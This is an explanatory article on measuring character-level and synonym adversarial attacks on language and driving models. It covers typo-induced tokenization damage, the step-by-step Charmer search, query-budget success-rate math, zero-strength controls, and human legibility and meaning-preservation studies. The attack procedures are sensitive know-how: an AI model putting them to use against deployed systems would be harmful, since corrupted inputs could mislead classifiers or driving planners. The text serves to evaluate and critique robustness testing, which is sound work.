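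A tokenizer can use a token only where the text matches it exactly. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 splits "directing" into "direct" and "ing" (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024, *From Tokens to Words*). If two letters are swapped to make "dirceting", the word no longer contains "direct", and the tokenizer has to use other, mostly shorter pieces, which appeared in unrelated words during the model's training. The model therefore loses the most informative token, even though a person sees just two letters out of order.

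Models can often recover a word that has been split into unusual tokens. Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have their own token and split each into two to five pieces without changing any letters, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They fed the pieces to Llama2-7B after 100 tokens of ordinary context. After each layer, they checked which word's embedding was closest to the model's internal state at the last piece. For 93.2% of the split words, it was the original word in at least one layer.

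They then repeated the test with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. The share of words recovered in at least one layer fell to 66%. In the best single layer it was about 40%, compared with more than 80% for correctly spelled words split into pieces. Recovery failed in every layer for about 7% of split words and 34% of words with typos, which suggests that wrong letters do more harm than extra pieces. The two groups may have differed in their number of pieces, so the comparison isn't exact. A model can also answer correctly without recovering every word, and context may supply the rest, so the 34% is not an error rate.

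The repair starts in the first two layers, where the last piece of a word draws heavily on the pieces before it. Later layers add a representation of the whole word, which Kaplan and colleagues detected for 85% of the words they examined. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a similar two-stage process in twelve models from eight families, also using correctly spelled words that had been artificially split into pieces. Neither result shows that a misspelled word goes through the same process, although the typo test makes it likely.

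Even extreme splitting leaves many words recoverable. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) splits correctly spelled text into single characters and looks for the original tokens in models' internal states. The best layer's recovery score ranges from 51.1 to 96.8 across models and datasets. Recovery is harder for words that the tokenizer always splits. When Kaplan and colleagues prompted Llama2-7B to repeat such a word from its internal state alone, it failed at every layer for 22.6% of them. Rare names and technical terms may therefore be fragile even when spelled correctly.

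*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for neurons, the model's smallest computing units, that respond to typos in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and compares cases in which the models cope with typos and cases in which they fail. When the models answered correctly despite a typo, more of these neurons were active between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. Word recovery in Llama2-7B also rises in this range. When the two larger Gemma 2 models answered wrongly, more of the active typo neurons were in the earliest layers. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the neurons repair the typos.

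### Edits that readers cannot see

An edit can also change the tokens without changing anything on the screen. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested 16 kinds of character edit on Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options. Across 566 synthetic items, invisible characters did as much damage as visible ones, and the loss of right answers closely followed the growth in the number of tokens. For one version of the model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. That version lost 72% of its right answers under the worst edit, which inserted invisible characters throughout the text, and 2.6% under an edit that left the tokens almost unchanged.

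The correlation doesn't establish that token growth caused the damage. Edits that add the most tokens also tend to alter the most characters, and the model accepts only 512 tokens, so heavy expansion may have pushed some of the text past that limit. All the versions tested also share one underlying model. Edit distance is a poor guide to legibility, since inserting one invisible character after every letter gives a character rate of about 100% and the reader notices nothing. Testing a range of perturbation strengths and recording the token count at each would show whether failures depend on the number of edits or on how the edits change the tokens.

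### Choosing where to put the edits

A light corruption does more damage if it hits the words that the answer depends on. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, built an attack called Charmer that looks for such places one character at a time:

1. It puts a space at each position in turn, including the gaps between characters, and records how far this moves the model towards a wrong answer.
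2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. At those positions it tries every available character, as well as deletion, and keeps the single edit that moves the model furthest.
4. It stops if the answer is now wrong, and otherwise repeats the procedure on the edited text.

The program measures how close the model is to a wrong answer by subtracting its score for the right category from its highest score for a wrong one. The attack succeeds once the difference reaches zero.

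The Charmer attack made the older classifier BERT mislabel every film review it had originally labeled correctly, with an average edit distance of 1.47. One edit was enough for 64% of them. The reviews averaged about 106 characters, so the typical attack changed roughly 1.4% of the text. News articles are longer and took 3.68 edits on average, with a success rate of 98.5%. On film reviews, a faster version of Charmer had a 95.5% success rate against the chat model Llama 2, with 2.55 edits. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that puts random typos in important words, reached 50.8% with 5.24 edits. These models date from 2018 to 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

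Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer on BERT under stricter rules. It could use only lowercase English letters, could not alter the same word twice or change a word's first or last letter, and had to leave words of fewer than four characters alone. It still succeeded on 96.7% of the reviews, with 1.86 edits on average, so its success did not depend on unusual symbols or on destroying short words.

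One experiment tested how much the choice of position matters by allowing a single edit and comparing ranked positions with random ones. The attack succeeded much less often with random positions, whether it tried one position or 70. Both versions tested the same number of candidate edits, so the gap comes from placement, although the ranking also used extra queries.

Charmer's low edit distances also come from extensive searching. An average film review has about 214 positions to rank. With a 60-character alphabet, the program would then test 20 × 61 = 1,220 edited versions before making its first edit. The final text differs from the original by one or two characters, but it is the best of more than 1,400 versions. The gap between chosen and random typos in the mathematics tests by Gan and colleagues also reflects searching, because their program tried a batch of typos in every round.

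The Polish tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues separate the two causes better, because each input gets only one altered version. One of their ranking methods, SHAP, estimates a word's contribution to a prediction by hiding different combinations of words. The paper plots the success rates for randomly chosen words but does not list the figures, so the table instead uses the simple gradient method, which did little better than random choice. The table shows how many words had to be altered with keyboard errors under each method to reach about the same success rate.

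| Classifier | Words chosen by SHAP | Success rate | Words chosen by the gradient method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3 | 12.7% | 9 | 12.5% |
| PolBERT | 2 | 9.1% | 7 | 8.9% |
| HerBERT | 3 | 7.8% | 8 | 7.6% |

Good placement cut the number of altered words by roughly two thirds. Placement can achieve a larger advantage than the table shows, because SHAP wasn't the best method for every classifier. With ten altered words, another method beat it on PolBERT by 23.0% to 18.8%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared placement with random words only for these small classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much placement helped against the larger language models in the same study.

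Targeted edits may also be harder for people to read. Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that altering the most important words can make key parts of a text unintelligible even to a human reader. If an attack garbles "left" in a driving instruction, a human driver loses the same information as the model. Random edits with the same edit distance would more often fall on words like "please", which the driver doesn't need.

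### What 100 tries do to the success rate

An attacker who can't tell which words matter can corrupt the text at random many times and keep whatever works. Suppose that every corruption has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. A single try leaves the output intact with probability 1 − p, and N tries in a row all leave it intact with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so

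ASR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/N)

Teymoorianfard and colleagues allowed 100 tries per scene. If tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, their 68.7% success rate for overall reasoning at σ = 0.1 corresponds to 1 − 0.313^0.01, or about 1.2% per try. The 86.7% rate at σ = 0.7 corresponds to about 2.0% per try. Under this simple model, the attack succeeds on about two-thirds of scenes at σ = 0.1 even though nearly 99 of every 100 light corruptions fail.

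The query budget also affects how much strength seems to matter. The next table shows the formula's results for both unrounded values of p at other budgets.

| Tries (N) | σ = 0.1 (p ≈ 1.2%) | σ = 0.7 (p ≈ 2.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 44.1% | 63.5% |
| 100 | 68.7% | 86.7% |
| 200 | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The gap between the two strengths is under one point with a single try, about 19 points with 50 tries, and under one point again with 500. A sweep can therefore look flat when the budget is very small or very large, even though the underlying probabilities don't change.

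### Scenes that fail easily

The assumption of equal p makes a second prediction, which the published results contradict. Without a limit on tries, the average wait for the first success would be 1/p. The reported average covers only attacks that succeed within N tries, and leaving out the slower ones reduces it to

1/p − N × (1 − ASR) / ASR

At σ = 0.4, the ASR for overall reasoning is 83.6%, which implies a success probability of p ≈ 1.8% per try and an expected 55.8 − 19.6 ≈ 36 tries per success, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues report 9.4. The same calculation also fails to match the reported figures for other targets and for the newer driving model, Alpamayo1.5.

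| Model and target | ASR | Tries per success if p were equal | Reported tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo1, overall reasoning | 83.6% | 36 | 9.4 |
| Alpamayo1, path | 33.6% | 47 | 18.6 |
| Alpamayo1, slowdown | 24.8% | 48 | 31.9 |
| Alpamayo1.5, overall reasoning | 42.2% | 46 | 8.9 |
| Alpamayo1.5, path | 11.5% | 49 | 21.5 |

Successful attacks came much sooner than they would if p were the same for every scene, probably because some scenes fail within a few tries and others hardly ever do. For overall reasoning on Alpamayo1, two groups of scenes are enough to reproduce both published numbers. If 83.6% of scenes fail on 10.6% of tries and the rest never fail, the ASR is 83.6% and the average success takes 9.4 tries. Real scenes won't divide this neatly, but the example shows how much the success rate can depend on whether p varies. The two-group split gives a success rate of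 56% with ten tries and 83.6% with 1,000, while equal p gives 17% and practically 100%.

The effect of the budget also suggests that p, the chance that a single try succeeds, differs between scenes. Teymoorianfard and colleagues chose a budget of 100 tries partly because most of their curves had nearly levelled off by then. If p were the same for every scene, doubling the budget to 200 would still have raised the success rate for overall reasoning from 83.6% to 97.3%.

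The formula therefore underestimates the average p. In the two-group example, the average chance per try is 8.9%, about five times the 1.8% from the formula. After the first success on an easy scene, further tries there can't raise the ASR, so a mixture of easy and hard scenes always produces a lower ASR than identical scenes with the same average p. The 1.2% and 2.0% for the lightest and heaviest settings are lower bounds on the average chance per try. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the success rate at both N = 1 and the full budget, or the number of failures in each scene.

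### Variation on clean text

A scene may be easy to break because the model's answer was already unstable. Language models commonly generate text by sampling each next token at random according to the probabilities they compute. Two runs on the same clean instruction can therefore mention different vehicles or plan different actions, and both may be reasonable. The language model that scores the difference may also give different scores from run to run.

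Teymoorianfard and colleagues compare each corrupted run with a single run on clean text. If repeating the clean instruction produced a large enough difference only 1.2% of the time, 100 repetitions would give an ASR of 68.7% without any corruption. The sweep has no row for clean text, so corruption may explain only part of the success rate at σ = 0.1.

The model's own variation almost certainly explains some of the attack's success. It can't explain the rise of 18 points between the lightest and heaviest settings, because it doesn't depend on σ. When a program repaired the corrupted text before the model read it, the success rate for overall reasoning at σ = 0.4 fell from 83.6% to 42.8%. If the model varies about as much on repaired text as on clean text, variation alone can produce a rate of no more than about 43% with 100 tries. At least 26 of the 68.7 points at σ = 0.1 would then come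 from corruption. This is a rough estimate because the repaired text wasn't identical to the original.

Clean instructions with different wording also changed the reasoning a little. Before any corruption, the ten malicious instructions produced average difference scores for overall reasoning between 0.12 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores combine the effect of the new wording with the model's own variation, and averages don't show how often the difference was large enough to count as a failure.

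The simulator tests by Teymoorianfard and colleagues handle variation better, because they involve no search and count only the deviation beyond a clean run's. Subtracting the clean run's deviation removes the drift it shares with the corrupted run, but leaves the random difference between them. Two clean runs might stray 0.3 and 0.9 metres from the true path. Treating the second as the corrupted run would give an excess of 0.6 metres, enough to pass the half-metre threshold if it lasted four steps. A simulated drive also contains many four-step stretches, any of which can count as a success.

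Requiring a change to last several steps removes some of these chance successes. For Alpamayo1's overall reasoning in the simulator, the success rate was 98% when the change had to last only one step and 50% when it had to last 11. The drop is more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper reports conflicting figures for the reasoning targets at the standard four steps, with 78% to 90% in the appendix and 48% to 62% in the main text.

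### The zero-strength control

Testing at σ = 0 would show how much of the success rate comes from the model's own variation. The tester stores one clean output for each scene as the reference, then runs the same clean instruction up to 100 more times. The sampling settings, scoring model, thresholds and stopping rule stay the same as in the attack. For 195 scenes this takes at most 19,500 queries, the same limit as for any other σ in the sweep. Turning sampling off would remove most of the variation, but the results would then apply only to a model run without sampling.

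If the control had produced a rate of 40%, the attack at σ = 0.1 would have added 28.7 points. That difference understates the effect of corruption, because scenes that already fail on clean text cannot get worse. If those scenes also fail under attack, the attack broke 48% of the scenes that had been stable (28.7 of the remaining 60 points).

Similar comparisons can isolate the other causes, as long as the tester changes one thing at a time.

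| Compare | Keep the same | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text in its usual tokens and in smaller ones | Every letter | Harm from splitting words |
| Clean text in smaller tokens and misspelled text | Number of tokens | Harm from wrong letters |
| Edits in random words and in chosen words | Edit distance, kind of edit, one try each | Placement |
| One random corruption and the best of N | Strength | Repeated tries |
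| N runs on clean text and N on corrupted text | Budget and scoring | Corruption beyond the model's own variation |

Feeding a model smaller tokens requires control over its tokenizer, so the two comparisons that use them are practical mainly for open models. The other comparisons only require sending queries to the model. For the placement test, a separate small model can choose the words, as in the Polish study, without using up tries on the model under test.

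## Whether people can still read corrupted letters

Such controls help explain why a model fails on corrupted text, but they don't show whether a person could have read the same text. Psychologists have studied how legible altered words are for decades, mostly by measuring how much the changes slow readers down.

### Swapped letters and replaced letters

People recognise a word more easily when two of its letters have been swapped than when those letters have been replaced with others, which psychologists call the transposed letter effect. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (2024) uses "mnokey" and "mrekey" as altered forms of "monkey". Both have the wrong letters in second and third place, so they would be equally poor matches if readers tied each letter to a fixed position. The effect suggests that readers register which letters a word contains more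 firmly than their exact order.

Swapped letters slow people down. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, every content word of more than four letters, or about 40% of all words, had letters swapped. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swaps were inside the words (an 11% loss), 189 when they were at the end (26%) and 163 when they were at the beginning (36%). They answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. The true slowdown is probably larger, because the short words and function words stayed intact.

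Replacing letters slows reading far more. Rayner and colleagues also summarise a 1975 experiment that measured reading time for text with replaced letters. The table shows both sets of results relative to the reading time for normal text, which is set to 1.

| Change | At the beginning | Inside | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | rpoblem, 1.6 | probelm, 1.1 | problme, 1.3 |
| Replaced with similar letters | qroblem, 2.5 | pncblem, 2 | problnc, 2 |
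| Replaced with dissimilar letters | fyoblem, 4 | prkylem, 3 | problky, 3 |

The two experiments had different readers and texts, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between swapping and replacing letters is large at every position. Replacing letters also reduced comprehension, except when inner letters were replaced with similar ones.

A swap keeps all of a word's letters, and readers are imprecise about the order of inner letters. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that when people misread the middle of a briefly shown word, they tend to transpose letters. The outer letters are easier to detect, possibly because they have a neighbour on only one side, so there is less to obscure them and they can be misplaced in only one direction. An edit at the beginning of a word therefore damages some of the reader's most reliable information.

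Changing capitals does less harm than replacing letters because each letter keeps its identity. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, tested 11 people on passages from a novel, showing one word at a time and adjusting the pace until each person read 80% of the words correctly. Readers averaged 401 words a minute on normal text, 339 (15% slower) on text in aLtErNaTiNg capitals, and 135 (66% slower) when a program randomly replaced letters with similar-looking ones.

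Their results fit a simple sum,

R = L + W + S

where R is the reading speed, L the contribution of recognising letters, W that of recognising whole words by their shape, and S that of guessing from the sentence. The average contributions were 245, 64 and 87 words a minute. Alternating capitals removes only W, the smallest of the three. Davis describes the slowdown from mixed capitals as substantial, and an earlier study that Pelli and Tillman cite put it at 21%, but either way it is much smaller than the loss from replaced letters.

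### The claim that letter order does not matter

A 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at the University of Nottingham found that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. In September 2003, a jumbled paragraph spread across the internet claiming that only the first and last letters of a word need to be in the right place. Davis traces this idea to Rawlinson's thesis. The paragraph credited research at Cambridge University, but nobody there had done such research.

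Davis gives a counterexample that follows the rule, with every first and last letter in place: "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs". The original is "Big council tax increases this year have squeezed the incomes of many pensioners". Most people will find the scrambled version much harder to read than the famous paragraph.

The famous paragraph is easy to read for other reasons. Words of two or three letters can't change under the rule, and they include most of the function words in a sentence. In many of the longer words, letters move only one place. The misspellings tend to preserve the word's sound ("toatl" for "total", not "ttaol") and tend not to form a different word, as "slat" for "salt" would. The text is also predictable, so readers can guess much of what comes next.

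Two programs that "scramble inner letters" can therefore produce very different text. "Straihgt" and "sgahirtt" both keep the first and last letters of "straight", but the first swaps two adjacent letters and the second moves five. An attack that mixes capitals, scrambling and character noise, like the one on the driving models, gets some of its edit distance from changes that readers tolerate well. The legibility of its output at a given σ probably depends mostly on how far it moves letters and how many it replaces.

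### Four ways to test legibility

Researchers have given readers several different tasks, and each can miss a problem that another would reveal.

| Method | What the reader does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Writes out the original text | The time and effort it took |
| Forced choice | Picks the more legible of two corrupted versions | Whether either version is legible, unless the reader can reject both |
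| Reading speed | Reads against the clock | Words read quickly but wrongly, unless someone also records errors |
| Label agreement | Does the model's task, such as judging a review positive or negative | Lost words that don't affect the label |

With label agreement, people and the model do the same task, so their scores are directly comparable. It is also the easiest test to pass, because a reader who can make out "wonderful" in an otherwise garbled film review will probably label it correctly. Transcription is safer for driving instructions, where one illegible word can change the route.

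With all four methods, a reader who has already seen the original is likely to find the corrupted version easier to read than a new reader would. Each person should therefore see only one version of a text, except in a forced choice, where both versions are corrupted. The choice of readers also matters, because a panel of students may cope better with corrupted text than the people who will use the system. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (2019) points out that most research on letter position has tested young adults.

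### Look-alike characters in people and models

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) used transcription to compare people with models as the share of altered characters grew. Its program, VIPER, replaces each character with a similar-looking one with probability p. The easiest version only adds accents, so "professor" might become "přôfêssoř". A second version uses the official descriptions of Unicode characters to choose a variant of the same letter. A third compares images of characters and may put in a different letter, such as "b" for "h".

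Six university staff and students with native or near-native English typed out the original sentences. The error rate was the edit distance between their answer and the original, divided by the length of the longer text. Errors became more frequent as p rose, except with accents, but even at p = 0.8 people recovered at least 93% of the characters with every kind of replacement. With accents, they got 75% of sentences exactly right, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences. Many of the errors in both were copying mistakes, such as the wrong type of quotation mark.

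Many words can be wrong even when readers recover 93% of characters. If errors were independent, a five-letter word would be fully correct only 0.93^5, or about 70%, of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster in numbers and a few hard words, so more of the other words would be correct. A tester should report the share of words or sentences recovered as well as the share of characters.

The models did much worse than people. Three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their clean score when VIPER altered 40% of the characters. A system that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when 10% were altered. The most robust model, a classifier of abusive comments, lost 30% only when 90% were altered.

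These scores don't show how much better people are than models, because the people copied sentences while the models labelled or converted them. Eger and colleagues chose copying because labelling parts of speech would have required trained annotators. It is more useful to compare how each group responded to different kinds of change. People found accents much easier to read than the variants from the Unicode descriptions, but the models' performance fell by almost the same amount with both. A tester could therefore have used accents against those models with almost no loss of attack strength.

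Seth and colleagues found that accents barely affected a later model, a classifier based on BERT, because its tokenizer strips most of them before the text reaches the model.

### How LEGIT collected and predicted judgements

Seth and colleagues built the LEGIT dataset so that researchers could rely on people's judgements of legibility instead of rules of thumb. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some of the letters with similar-looking ones from a set of 12,287 Unicode characters. Three settings controlled the corruption: the share of letters to replace (n), the method for ranking characters by visual similarity, and how far down that ranking to go (k). At k = 1, the program picked the closest match, and at k = 25 it picked a much less similar character. They tried five ranking methods on a small sample and kept three, which used the text recognition model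 TrOCR, the image model CLIP, and a direct comparison of pixels.

They recruited 150 annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after excluding 686 people who failed the first quality check. Each annotator saw two corrupted versions of a word without the original and could answer that the first was more legible, the second was more legible, both were equally legible, or neither was legible. If an annotator preferred one version, that version also counted as legible, but whether the other was legible remained unknown.

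The annotation ran in three rounds. After each one, Seth and colleagues brought the settings of the paired versions closer together to make the comparisons harder. Three people judged every pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, and two agreed on another 43.6%. The researchers discarded the remaining 7.3%, which left 21,660 pairs in the whole dataset.

They then trained models on two tasks: classifying a corrupted word as legible or not, and picking the more legible of two corrupted versions. The best model, based on TrOCR, takes an image of the corrupted word next to the original and returns a score. A score above zero means the word is legible, and the version with the higher score counts as more legible.

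The measure for the first task is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of words the model calls legible that people also found legible, and R (recall) is the share of legible words that the model identifies. The best model had a precision of 0.914 and a recall of 0.895, for an F1 of 0.91. It picked the more legible version 86% of the time. The table compares it with simpler predictors.

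| Predictor | F1, legible or not | Accuracy, more legible of two |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0.677 | 0.500 |
| The settings n and k only | 0.665 | 0.744 |
| Pixel comparison | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| ByT5-base, a text-only language model | 0.889 | 0.769 |
| TrOCR, trained on both tasks | 0.905 | 0.858 |

The model's F1 was 0.91, but answering "legible" every time already gives 0.68. The model did worse on harder cases, scoring 0.726 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced and 76% accuracy on pairs with similar shares of replaced letters. Its F1 was 0.960 where all three annotators agreed and 0.850 where only two did. Many of its errors therefore concern words on which people also disagree.

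A tester could use the model to filter out illegible text, but a precision of 0.914 means that about one in twelve words that pass would be illegible to people. If ten corrupted words in a sentence all passed and the errors were independent, the chance that people could read all ten would be 41%. The test set was designed to include borderline words, so precision should be higher on lightly corrupted text.

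Context would also make corrupted words easier to read. The annotators saw single words, and Seth and colleagues regard the annotators' judgements as a lower bound on legibility in a sentence. Pelli and Tillman's study supports this, since people read text with replaced letters at 135 words a minute in normal sentences and 93 when the words were in random order. LEGIT also covers only replaced letters, not inserted, deleted or swapped ones. It excludes three-letter words because a corrupted word can look like a different correct one. An annotator who saw "ban" would call it perfectly legible without knowing that the original was "man".

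### Punctuation and reading speed

Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) studied inserted characters in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*. They adapted the Test of Word Reading Efficiency, in which a person reads a list of words aloud while someone records the speed and errors. Their program selected each word with a probability of 0.8 and then inserted a character between its letters with the same probability. Two people took the 36-item test.

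| Inserted characters | Words per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 0% |
| Apostrophes | 63.4 | 1.4% |
| Mixed punctuation | 32.5 | 6.2% |
| Letters | 7.0 | 71.4% |

Inserted apostrophes reduced reading speed by 27%, and inserted letters reduced it by 92%. Readers can presumably tell at a glance that an apostrophe in the middle of a word doesn't belong there, whereas an extra letter could be part of the spelling. The difference is larger once errors are counted. With inserted letters, the two readers attempted an average of seven words in the minute allowed and misread five, so they read only two words a minute correctly, compared with about 62 with apostrophes. The result for letters rests on only about 14 attempted words, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

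Inserting apostrophes damaged a BERT classifier of film reviews about as much as inserting letters did. At this strength, a tester who inserts letters instead of apostrophes gains little or no attack success and produces text that almost nobody can read.

Formento and colleagues also tested label agreement. Two reviewers correctly labeled texts with inserted apostrophes and hyphens 98% of the time. People can score almost perfectly on this test even if they read much more slowly, so a high score can't establish that a text is easy to read.

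### Why edit distance is a poor stand-in for legibility

Formento and colleagues give an example that inserts 11 characters into the word "financially" in two ways. Inserting full stops produces "f.i.n.a.n.c.i.a.l.l.y.", and inserting random letters produces "fdiunlavnyckiwaulvlwyv". Both versions have an edit distance of 11, but only the first is easy to read.

The same thing happens with swaps and replacements. Eight of the nine altered forms of "problem" in the earlier table have an edit distance of 2, and their reading times range from 1.1 to 4 times normal. The ninth, "qroblem", has an edit distance of 1 but took longer to read than any of the swaps.

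Applied to the driving instruction, the easiest and hardest of those edits give these two lines:

| Edit in seven words | Text | Edit distance | Word rate | Character rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two inner letters | Plesae contniue straihgt thruogh the next juntcion befroe turinng left | 14 | 70% | 20% |
| Replace the first two letters | Mgease kpntinue gmraight cyrough the next dknction yhfore gfrning left | 14 | 70% | 20% |

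The two lines have the same edit distance, word rate and character rate, but most people will read the first with little trouble and have to puzzle over the second. Edit distance counts every edit equally, regardless of where it falls in the word or whether it moves a letter, replaces it or adds a mark that readers ignore. A limit on edit distance can therefore keep legibility roughly constant only if the kind and position of the edits stay the same.

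### Language models as judges of legibility

Testing legibility with people is slow, and an attack with 100 tries per input can produce thousands of corrupted texts. A tester may instead use a language model to judge whether each text is legible, or have it write out the original and count the text as legible if the output is correct. Either method may misjudge legibility for people, because the corruptions that cause a model to make errors may differ from those that people struggle to read.

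A model may fail on text that people can read. Seth and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s. They gave it 1,000 corrupted words that annotators had judged legible, ten at a time, with four solved examples in each group. An answer counted as correct if it matched the original after a program removed endings such as "-ing". Accuracy fell as the share of altered letters rose. It was also lower on the LEGIT words than on the same words corrupted by VIPER, which nobody had checked for legibility. Using GPT-3's accuracy to judge legibility would therefore have wrongly favoured the VIPER words.

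Reading the text from an image doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Without training on LEGIT, the standard version of TrOCR transcribed "Mex!(0" literally, while a person would read it as "Mexico".

A model may also succeed on text that people can't read. Even simple software can do this. Davis mentions a program that deciphers scrambled words much better than people do. A program can check every arrangement of the letters against a dictionary, which a reader doesn't do. GPT-3 is too old for its scores to be a good guide to current models, and a stronger model would probably recover more of the LEGIT words. But a judge that is better at decoding is also more likely to rate text as readable when people can't read it. Successful attacks that use such text would then be counted as model failures on readable input.

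Comparing the model judge with people on a sample of texts shows how often it rejects legible texts and how often it approves illegible ones. Suppose people can transcribe 200 of 400 corrupted texts, and the model can transcribe 320, including 190 of those 200. The model approves 95% of the legible texts, but 130 of the 320 texts it approves, or 41%, are illegible to people. The sample should cover every strength and kind of edit in the test, because a model that agrees with people on swapped letters may not agree with them on look-alike characters. The model should also work without the original text, because with it, the model can match almost any string of letters to the original.

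## Whether changed words keep the meaning

Attacks that swap whole words leave the text legible but may change its meaning, as when "left" becomes "right" in a driving instruction. A model that then plans a different route hasn't failed, because the correct route has changed too.

To check whether changed words keep the meaning, researchers ask people whether the original and altered texts mean the same thing, or test whether people give both texts the same label, which is an easier test to pass.

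### Ratings of two synonym attacks

TextFooler, an attack from 2019, replaces the most influential words in a text with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. GeneticAttack searches for synonyms with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising versions of a text. Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of how well each preserved the meaning, on their five-point scale. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that they proposed.

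The original label no longer fit some of the altered reviews. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier BERT changed its prediction from negative to positive, which is arguably correct. In another review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported much better results. Its judges called each altered text similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and film reviews averaged 0.91. Morris and colleagues' rating of 3.37 for film reviews altered by TextFooler converts to 0.59 on this scale. The two studies attacked different classifiers, but part of the gap probably comes from asking judges about similarity instead of meaning.

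### Tighter thresholds and their cost

Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that would match human judgement. They first had people rate whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. With this minimum, they generated texts at five thresholds for whole-sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The researchers also rejected any change in which LanguageTool, a free rule-based grammar checker, found a new error. The resulting attack, which they call TFAdjusted, uses the same search method as TextFooler.

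| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

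Attack success dropped from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, and the Yelp texts still fell just short of the minimum rating. Judges' accuracy at telling altered film reviews from real ones also dropped, from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

The word threshold reduced attack success the most. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, success on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. The stricter rules also reduced perturbation strength. Successful attacks on these reviews changed 11.1% of the words on average, down from 18.9%, although the researchers had not lowered any cap on the number of changes.

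Holding the rules constant also changed the ranking of the attacks. TextFooler's published success rates had been higher than GeneticAttack's, but under identical rules GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% with the strict settings). It needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search.

Developers often add successful attacks to a model's training data, where an example whose meaning has changed has the wrong label. Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes training set, producing 7,382 examples with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust. Because TextFooler produced about nine times as many examples,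 it is hard to attribute the difference in accuracy to quality alone.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine attacks in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, compared with two in the survey by Morris and colleagues. They used 378 participants and over 3,000 film and business reviews, in which the attacks had changed up to 40% of the words. Each participant first saw five original and five altered reviews in random order, labelled each positive or negative, rated its clarity, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Participants then learned how many words had changed in four more altered texts and tried to find them, before comparing these texts with the originals.

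The table gives the share of texts that people labelled correctly, the share they suspected a computer had altered, and their average rating, from 1 to 4, of how well the texts kept their meaning.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
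| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
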